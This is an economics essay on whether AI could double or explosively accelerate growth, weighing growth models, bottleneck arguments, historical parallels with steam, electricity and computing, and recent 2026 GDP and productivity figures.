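The model is semi-endogenous, like those in the previous section, and uses the same long-run elasticity of about 0.35. AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so the research budget grows only because GDP does. In the extreme scenario, research input ends up about 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, which raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. If research input stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades, and the model stops at 2030.

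Korinek and colleagues call the 0.6 percent a likely lower bound. Their model leaves out the feedback loop in which better research improves AI, which then automates more work and speeds up research again. They instead include any such progress in their assumptions about how much AI saves on each task. More than one outside reviewer thought Korinek and colleagues might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

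The assumption about research input matters even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to multiply research effort more than a thousandfold, whereas in this estimate it rises by about a third. Research adds little by 2030 if AI helps researchers no more than it helps everyone else, but the estimate does not cover the case where AI could replace most researchers within a few years.

### Broad automation or research?

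In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work throughout the economy, not from research. They pointed out that deliberate research explains only part of past growth. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment, and from firms learning by experience and adopting better methods.

They also argued that researchers do much more than reason, since they run equipment, manage projects and work with other people. AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so research would not be fully automated long before everything else. Soon afterwards, both men helped found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

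A rough calculation supports them over ten years. Cognitive workers earn about 37 percent of American GDP (0.62 × 0.6), so halving the cost of their work would raise productivity by about 19 percent, before extra investment. Halving the cost of research would let the country do twice as much research for the same money. By the calculation in the previous section, that would make the stock of ideas about 6 percent larger after ten years and 27 percent larger in the very long run.

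But this comparison assumes that AI cuts the cost of research and of ordinary work equally. In the same calculation, a thousandfold rise in research input increased ideas more than fivefold after ten years. Erdil and Barnett's case therefore relies heavily on their second argument, that AI won't be able to replace researchers long before it can replace everyone else. For research that needs no laboratory, AI's results in mathematics are evidence against this argument. The argument looks much stronger for drugs and materials, where people still run most of the experiments.

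### Growth without a dominant inventor

In the substantial scenario, growth could double without a system that out-invents industries. AI only has to make 12 percent of the economy's work 36 percent cheaper, for example by processing insurance claims or ordering stock for shops. Competition between AI suppliers might help, because lower prices would make AI worth using for more tasks.

Keeping growth doubled is harder. Aghion and Bunel expect the adoption of AI to raise growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did. A second decade at 4 percent would require another 21 percent gain. AI would have to keep getting cheaper or taking on new kinds of work, unless research had sped up by then.

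## Could growth keep accelerating, or do the slowest tasks limit it?

Some economists think sufficiently advanced AI would keep taking over new work and speed up research, and that growth could then rise past 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. At that rate, world output would double in under three years. Other economists expect the work that machines do badly to limit overall growth.

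### When every input can be built

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy begins with the limits on what investment can increase. A firm can spend its profits on more machines, but no investment will produce more thirty-year-old engineers by next year. Davidson argues that until about 1880, higher output did increase the number of workers. More food kept more people alive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. This feedback loop ended when families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. AI systems and robots that could do any job would restore it, because a country could use extra output to build more of these workers.

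Ideas make this loop especially strong. A country that doubles its factories and workers can make twice as much with its existing designs, since any number of factories can use the same design. If the designs improve too, output more than doubles.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when growth would keep accelerating. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when everything that can be built increases by 1 percent. Let ε be the long-run elasticity of ideas with respect to research input. Growth accelerates if:

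β + ε > 1

Capital is the only input that can be built at present, and it earns about a third of income, so β is about 0.33. Erdil and Besiroglu put ε at 0.32, close to the 0.35 used earlier. The sum is 0.65, below the 1 needed for growth to keep accelerating. If machines could replace all labour, β would be close to 1 and the sum would be about 1.3. The value of ε already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so that wouldn't prevent acceleration. Something else, such as a shortage of land or energy, would have to push β below 0.68.

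Growth could accelerate even without faster research. Trammell and Korinek review the economic models and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to reach 30 percent a year without any new technology:

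cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

An economy that invests 20 percent of its output needs AI workers that cost $15,000 or less each. One estimate puts the cost of enough computing to match a human brain at the same amount, in 2023 prices. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If it is ten times higher than assumed, each AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would help. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would fall tenfold in about eight years.

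The $15,000 also excludes the cost of a robot body. An industrial welding robot cost around $100,000 when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. If chips and robots wore out by 30 percent a year, the required investment would double to 40 percent of output, a share only a few fast-growing Asian economies have reached. Supply was another problem, because all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million such workers. By this calculation, explosive growth is conceivable without faster research, but only with much cheaper robots and far more chips.

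### How likely is explosive growth?

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI robots can do every job more cheaply than people. He sees a less than 50 percent chance that some bottleneck would keep world growth below 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all work arrives in time, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

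These are judgements informed by models, not model results, and they assume that the necessary AI exists. Without that assumption, the chance of explosive growth must be lower. But 30 percent is about ten times the current growth rate of world output, so growth could fall far short of 30 percent and still double.

### Why some things stay expensive

A nursery worker can't look after ten times as many toddlers as one could in 1950, but nurseries have to pay wages that compete with those in industries where output per worker has risen sharply. Childcare therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods and takes a larger share of spending. William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. As spending shifts towards the work that improves most slowly, that work increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows.

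Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In their model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while. Growth stays faster only if people keep automating more tasks or automate all of them. A single essential task that people can't automate or improve is enough to prevent explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks that limit growth weak links. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. They calculate that if AI did everything software now does, infinitely well and at no cost, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent, because nothing else would have improved.

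### A ceiling that still leaves room

The same reasoning gives a limit on how much AI can raise output while some work remains beyond it. Suppose AI makes a share s of all spending free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. If labour can move between tasks, and ignoring capital, output can rise at most by a factor of:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Suppose half of all work is automated (s = 0.5) and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (σ = 0.5). Twice as many people can then do the other half, which doubles output. The automated half also no longer limits output, because there is as much of it as anyone can use, and this doubles output again. Output can therefore rise at most fourfold. In their calculation for software, Jones and Tonetti keep everyone in their present tasks. Doing the same here would remove the first doubling, so output could at most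 double.

A fourfold rise spread over 30 years adds about 4.7 percent a year (4^(1/30) ≈ 1.047). The table shows the ceiling for other values, and how many years growth could run at 4 percent instead of 2 before reaching it. The lower number of years applies if workers stay in their present tasks, and the higher number applies if they move to other tasks.

| Share of spending made free | Elasticity | Ceiling if workers stay | Ceiling if workers move | Years of doubled growth |
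|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 9 to 30 |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 21 to 42 |
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 15 to 51 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 36 to 71 |
| Nine tenths | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 51 to 169 |
| Nine tenths | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 119 to 237 |

Bottlenecks can thus prevent endless acceleration and still allow decades of doubled growth. But the ceiling only shows what is possible. Making a third of all spending free would be an enormous achievement, and if it took a century, growth would rise by much less than 2 percentage points.

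The elasticity matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but those measure how easily capital replaces labour, whereas Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for how easily one task replaces another. When labour becomes expensive, firms automate more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour even if the tasks themselves can't replace each other. The higher estimates therefore probably overstate the ceiling.

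### What happened when firms automated before

Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines as soon as that costs no more than paying people. Because the costs are equal at the switch, the gain comes afterwards, as machines get better at the task faster than people would have, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across American business. If firms had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the later growth in TFP would not have happened.

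Jones and Tonetti measured how much firms had automated by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". The historical result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half of its estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

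Jones and Tonetti then simulated two scenarios. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model is no longer useful. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

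The faster simulation puts economic growth at 4.2 percent in 2020. Actual growth has been well below that, so its later dates are probably too early as well. In the slower simulation, growth does not double within the lifetime of most people now working. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect an outcome in between.

Their figures have also changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a 4 percent output gain by 2040 and a growth explosion that may be detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post, gives 13 percent growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario, up from just under 10 percent in their March version. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

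Much of the long-run result comes down to the strength of one feedback loop. When total output grows by 1 percent, some of the extra goes into research and machines, which eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below one, growth per person settles at:

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

For American business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, economic growth would reach 19 percent, but only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent. For the computer industry, they estimate Φ at 2.06, far above the threshold for an explosion. No one can measure Φ precisely enough to tell 0.95 from 1.05, so the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about the distant future.

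### How fast human work would have to shrink

As long as capital's share of income is stable, automation in this model adds x / (1 − σ) percentage points to annual growth, where x is the yearly percentage fall in the share of tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, which gives about 2.4 points a year.

Doubling growth from 2 to 4 percent would require automation to proceed a little less than twice as fast as in the past. That means raising x from 1.7 to about 3.1 percent, so that the share of tasks left to people halves every 22 years instead of every 40. Explosive growth of 30 percent would require automation to proceed about 12 times as fast as in the past, with x at about 21 percent, so that the share halves every three years.

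Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. Suppose σ is 0.5, automated tasks become free, and workers move to whatever is left. Cutting the human share of tasks from 50 to 49 percent then raises output by 4 percent, while cutting it from 5 to 4 percent raises output by 56 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue from this pattern that even steady automation would end in explosive growth, as long as it eventually covered every task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more cautious. He argues from the same logic that the vast majority of weak links have to go before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains. For example, a computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

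The two views differ mainly on how long full automation would take. If AI takes over the last tenth of human work within ten years of taking over the first half, the slowest tasks barely limit growth. If that takes a century, growth could be faster for a generation without becoming explosive.

### When research fields speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) looks at how progress in one field helps others. Better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers develop software. Alongside this technological loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's account, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

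Two loops that would fade separately can keep each other going. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further a percent in software and c percent in chips, while a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to b percent in chips and d percent in software. If a and b are both below one, neither field can sustain its own acceleration. Together they can if:

c × d > (1 − a) × (1 − b)

With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and both c and d at 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.10, so progress accelerates. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test of software research alone could miss an acceleration that involves several industries.

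Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of other sectors, simulated output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is compatible with the ceiling above, which applies only while the share of work that AI can't do stays fixed. If that share keeps shrinking quickly, the ceiling keeps rising.

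The simulation starts from fully automated software research, which is a demanding assumption because people at Anthropic still supervise even the work that Claude leads. It explores what might follow full automation but doesn't estimate when that will happen.

### What could run short

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. But if five independent obstacles each had a 13 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one would do so (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the obstacles aren't independent, because AI capable of getting around one would probably get around others. This lowers the combined chance, but it also means that several obstacles could turn out to be serious at once.

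Many physical tasks that are easy for people, such as walking through a cluttered room or folding clothes, are hard for robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what this could mean for growth. If computing power is limited, people can remain necessary simply because automating physical work takes too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, people remain necessary if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

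Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even slow automation would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years. They concede that a 10,000-fold increase in output spread over 80 years would not be explosive, but it would still mean growth of about 12 percent a year. Growth could also double for some time without robots. If AI did for free all the cognitive work that now earns 37 percent of American GDP, and σ were 0.5, output could rise 1.6-fold if the workers it replaced stayed idle, or 2.5-fold if they moved into physical jobs. That would allow 24 to 48 years of doubled growth, although reaching 48 years would require millions of accountants and managers to become builders and carers.

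**Energy and land.** Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to expand as fast as output, habitable land would run out after 16 years of growth at 30 percent, but only after 107 years at 4 percent. Land and energy could therefore limit how long explosive growth lasts, but would hardly limit doubled growth this century. However, total supply is a poor guide to how quickly anyone can build power stations and grids.

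**Factories and equipment.** Growth of 30 percent a year requires factories, power stations and machines to multiply almost as quickly. The best precedent is China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI that helped with construction could plausibly double that. But China's growth was catch-up growth, while an economy growing at 30 percent would soon have to build things nobody had built before. The difficulty of building this quickly is a stronger objection to explosive growth than land or energy, but a much weaker objection to growth of 4 percent.

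Some other bottleneck could also appear. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since farming began, and one new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population stopped growing with output. Erdil and Besiroglu use this history to estimate a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth rises a further tenfold. They then lower that estimate because no specific candidate looks strong enough to them. One past case is too little evidence for much confidence either way.

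Governments could slow growth from AI by restricting the training of large models, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or forbidding developers to train on certain data. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay AI's effects rather than prevent them, because the economic and military rewards are so large and the cost of training keeps falling. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to stop its industrial technology from spreading abroad by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got around the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s.

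That example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, not how hard it is to restrict its use at home. Many countries have limited nuclear power for decades despite its economic value. Davidson notes in his report for Open Philanthropy that a single country without such limits would be enough for explosive growth. But one country would not be enough to double growth in most large economies, so regulation is more likely to prevent a broad doubling than to prevent explosive growth from happening somewhere.

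**Demand for human service.** People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also prefer a human therapist, teacher or carer, however good the machine is. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, such as running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia who is confused at night.

Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on a human for only 5 to 10 percent of present tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise more than a thousandfold. Even if the share were 25 percent and the elasticity only one third, the ceiling would be eightfold. Reaching that ceiling in eight years would mean explosive growth, and reaching it in 30 would add about 7 percent a year. The 5 to 10 percent is a guess, and the share could rise as people grow richer and spend more on each other's company, but it would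 have to rise very far to prevent a few decades of doubled growth.

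## Did earlier technologies double growth, and for whom?

Economists can't determine from models how quickly AI will spread or how much the slowest work will hold it back, but they can study earlier inventions that went through the same process. Steam power, electricity and computing each spread through much of the economy and led to many further inventions. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, and many expect AI to be another.

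### Steam took about 80 years

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but for decades it hardly affected British growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points in 1850–70, then fell to 0.21.

To get these figures, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, then added the savings from cheaper power. From 1850 to 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and the owners' share was 1.2 percent, which gives 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper power added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26.

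Steam spread slowly because early engines burned so much coal that water wheels could still compete. In 1830 water supplied as much power as steam. A textile mill near Manchester paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

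British growth did speed up in this period. Crafts's growth accounts imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by about 1.2 percent from 1831 to 1873. Steam directly explains about a third of that acceleration. It also had indirect benefits that Crafts did not measure. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's *A General Purpose Technology at Work* studies an improved steam engine, the Corliss, which helped American manufacturers move away from the rivers that had powered their mills.

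Growth per worker in Britain therefore more than doubled, but it took many inventions. Much of the world did not share in this growth. Output per person in China and India hardly rose for most of the nineteenth century.

### Electricity took about 40

The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, but electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. That share took another two decades to reach half. Manufacturers already had working steam engines and needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, so many waited until their old buildings wore out.

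David attributed about half of a five-percentage-point rise in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electric motors. If manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, that added roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to overall growth. The gains were again uneven. In 1930, only about a tenth of American farms had electricity.

Companies began selling computers in 1951, and the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. American productivity did not surge until the late 1990s, so the lag was about 45 years counting from the first date, or 25 from the second. Three technologies are too few to establish that lags are getting shorter, especially when the start date for computing is so debatable.

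In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel (1994) replied that nobody should have expected computer hardware to add much to growth in the 1980s. Including software and telecoms equipment, computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth from 1974 to 1990, already more than steam ever had. A little under 0.2 points of that comes from adjusting computer prices for quality, which Crafts could not do for steam engines.

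### The American boom of 1995 to 2004

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5 percent a year in American business from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. From 1995 to 2004 it grew nearly twice as fast, by about 2.8 percent a year. But hours worked grew more slowly than before, so GDP growth rose only from just under 3 percent a year to a little over 3 percent.

The table uses later estimates by Oliner and Sichel, which Crafts reproduces, to show where the extra productivity growth came from.

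| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Better productivity in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing accounts for all of the increase, and the contribution of everything else hardly changed. The companies that made computing equipment produced only 2.5 percent of output, yet their own productivity gains provided almost a third of the growth in 1996–2001. Without computers, firms might have invested in other equipment, so growth would not necessarily have been 0.64 percent.

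Most industries saw some improvement, but Kevin Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* traces virtually all of the overall acceleration to industries that made information technology or used it heavily. The consultancy McKinsey attributed nearly all of the net gain to six of 59 industries: computer manufacturing, chip manufacturing, telecoms, securities trading, wholesale and retail. The gains extended beyond one sector, but growth in most industries came nowhere near doubling.

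Productivity kept growing quickly for several years after 2000, even though spending on information technology, which had started the boom, fell sharply when the technology sector collapsed. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, suggest that firms under pressure to restore their profits raised productivity by restructuring and cutting costs. A firm can't keep raising productivity this way for long.

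Growth fell to about 1.3 percent a year in the decade after 2004. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. The most likely explanation is that these industries had already made the large one-off gains. Retailers, for example, had reorganised their warehouses and stock control around computers and could not get the same benefit again.

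Experts did not foresee how far productivity growth would fall. After it had already slowed, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade, but the actual rate was little more than half that.

### Why much of Europe missed it

European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, but growth in output per hour in the 15 countries then in the European Union fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1973–95 to 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. Over the same periods, American growth in output per hour rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, who compiled these figures, found that much of the gap was in services such as retail, wholesale and finance. Europe also had fewer companies making computers and chips, though Finland and Sweden benefited from their telecoms equipment industries.

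Management seems to have mattered too. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that businesses in Britain owned by American multinationals got more out of information technology than those owned by other multinationals, though all of them operated under British law and could hire from the same workforce. The American firms were stricter about promoting good performers and removing poor ones, which probably made it easier to reorganise work around computers.

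The later slowdown was much more widespread than the boom. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, which must include most of the European ones.

### Spending that the statistics miss

The need to reorganise could also explain why new technologies sometimes seem to lower productivity at first. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out that firms adopting a new technology invest heavily in training, software and better ways of working. National accounts count the staff who do this work but measure the investments themselves poorly.

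Suppose a firm's staff normally make goods worth 100 a year. One year, a tenth of them redesign the firm's work around a new computer system instead of making goods. Statisticians record output of 90 from the same staff, so productivity seems to fall by 10 percent, even though the staff have also produced a new way of working worth 10. Later, everyone goes back to making goods, and the new system raises output to 105. Measured productivity jumps by 17 percent, which overstates the improvement because part of it is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

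Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected American TFP for this kind of hidden investment. Their estimate was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Corrected TFP therefore grew only about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than official TFP over that period, so hidden investment explains little of the roughly 1.5-point fall in labour productivity growth after 2004.

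"The Productivity J-Curve" found in 2018 that intangible investment related to AI had a small but growing effect on measured productivity. If firms are now spending much more on reorganising around AI, weak productivity figures could hide real progress. But a firm that wastes its money on a failed AI project looks the same in the statistics at first, so the J-curve is a reason to wait for better evidence rather than to expect a boom.

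### Hanson's growth modes

Over the past two million years, the growth rate has risen far more than twofold. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides that time into three periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Mode | World output doubles every | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003 percent |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08 percent |
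| Industry, once the transition is complete | 6.3 years | 11.6 percent |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and Hanson expected growth under industry to become about 144 times as fast as under farming. When he wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, so he thought the move to industry was only partly complete.

Hanson fitted a curve made up of successive growth modes to 54 estimates of world output. Each mode has a starting level and a growth rate, and two more numbers set how abruptly one mode gives way to the next. He chose these eight numbers to minimise the squared errors, measured in logarithms so that the small economies of the past count as much as today's. The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a simple curve of continuous acceleration.

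Hanson then asked what would happen if the next jump were as large as one of the last two. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 or 144 gives a doubling time of about 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. This forecast relies on only two jumps, regardless of the number of data points. According to the abstract of a later version, the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent forecast by Hanson, in which the economy doubles every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries.

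The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as one of the earlier two, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other methods give dates between 2067 and 2120. When he fitted his preferred model only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but the actual increase was 37-fold. After 2000, the world economy took about 19 years to double, and it has not sped up towards a six-year doubling time.

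Farming also did little for the average person. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson used, estimated early output from population, assuming that living standards barely changed. The much faster growth under farming was therefore almost entirely growth in the number of people.

### How much of the ancient data is guesswork?

Most of the early population figures come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) shows that many of the atlas's numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 percent of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. An exponential curve fitted to such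 data will therefore partly reflect that expectation.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion. He traces one widely used set of estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph. He thinks the evidence fits a one-off speed-up around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits millennia of accelerating growth.

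*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) argues that continuous acceleration of growth is a serious possibility. In Roodman's model, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. If this continued, output would become infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman doesn't take that literally, and his model fits the recent past poorly. American output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

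Similar extrapolations have failed before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict, in 1909, that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked within a decade and has slowed since.

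*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) questions whether productivity normally grows by a steady percentage. It finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises in roughly equal steps, which became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. As with crop yields, equal steps are a shrinking percentage of a rising total, so AI would have to make the steps larger to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.

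Growth has clearly more than doubled in the past, even allowing for the weak data. If the ancient population estimates were wrong by a factor of three, growth before 1500 would still have been a small fraction of today's 3 percent a year. But the data are far too poor to show whether growth rose in sudden jumps, and forecasts like Hanson's depend on such jumps.

### What AI has in common with each

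AI currently looks more like computing than farming. Firms buy it as a tool and have to rearrange work around it, as software companies are finding with their unreviewed code. Much of the early gain is also going to the companies that make the equipment.

American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year, and it may have done so because steam, electricity and computing each replaced the fading benefits of earlier inventions. AI could be as important as electricity and still only keep growth from falling, rather than double it.

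Farming and industry differed from other technologies because they removed a limit on growth. Farming let the same land feed many more people, and industry let output grow much faster than population. AI would do the same if firms could build AI workers in any number, as the models of explosive growth assume.

Hanson's account of how a new mode takes over suggests looking for a part of the economy that keeps growing very fast until it speeds up the whole. This happens very rarely. Some part of the economy is nearly always growing very fast, but it usually slows down as the size of everything else limits it. Suppose businesses run by AI make up 1 percent of an economy and grow by 40 percent a year, while the rest grows by 2 percent. After five or six years they would make up 5 percent of the economy and total growth would reach 4 percent, though the other 95 percent would still be growing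 by 2 percent. If the AI businesses kept up their pace for ten years, total growth would pass 9 percent, but computing slowed down long before it could have such an effect.

AI is spreading between countries much faster than steam did. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in 2022. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but had fallen further behind in how much they used them. A clinic in Kenya can rent the same AI model as a hospital in Boston, but it also needs reliable electricity, digital records and staff with time to act on the answers.

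Most of the ten largest economies already have these things, so doubling growth in six of them wouldn't require waiting decades for AI to arrive. Europe also had them in 1995, along with the same computers as the United States, but its productivity growth still fell.

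## Is growth speeding up yet?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if it kept up one quarter's pace. Growth of 4.3 percent is nearly twice the economy's usual pace, but it covers only three months, and the rate in the previous quarter was 2.2 percent.

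Growth over a full year is a better guide. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) gives 1.3 percent for the euro area in the year to the third quarter, and ABC Money's *UK economy grows 0.2% in September as August is revised to zero* (2026) gives 1.9 percent for the United Kingdom. WAM's *EU* (2026), a news agency's summary of European figures, gives 2.1 percent for the United States, which November's revision raises to about 2.3 percent. The table compares these rates with rounded averages for the previous ten years. The figures for China and Japan are for 2025.

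| Economy | Latest yearly GDP growth | Average of the previous ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 percent | 2.4 percent | 1.0 |
| Euro area | 1.3 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.9 |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.5 |
| China | About 5 percent | 5.7 percent | 0.9 |
| Japan | About 1 percent | 0.5 percent | About 2 |

Only Japan's growth has doubled, and only for one year. Its average is low partly because output fell by about 4 percent in 2020. None of the five comes close to the five years of doubled growth that the test requires.

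### Output per hour

Labour productivity is more relevant to AI than GDP, because GDP also rises when more people work. In American business outside farming, productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Doubling the earlier rate would require 3 percent. The recent average also includes the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect.

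In the euro area, GDP rose by 1.3 percent and employment by 0.4 percent, so output per worker rose by about 0.9 percent. That growth rate averaged only about 0.3 percent over the previous decade, so it has also more than doubled, though from a very low base.

British productivity growth comes closest to a meaningful doubling. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour rose by 4.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 2.5 percent in the year after. This averages about 3.3 percent a year, two and a half times the 1.3 percent average since 1997.

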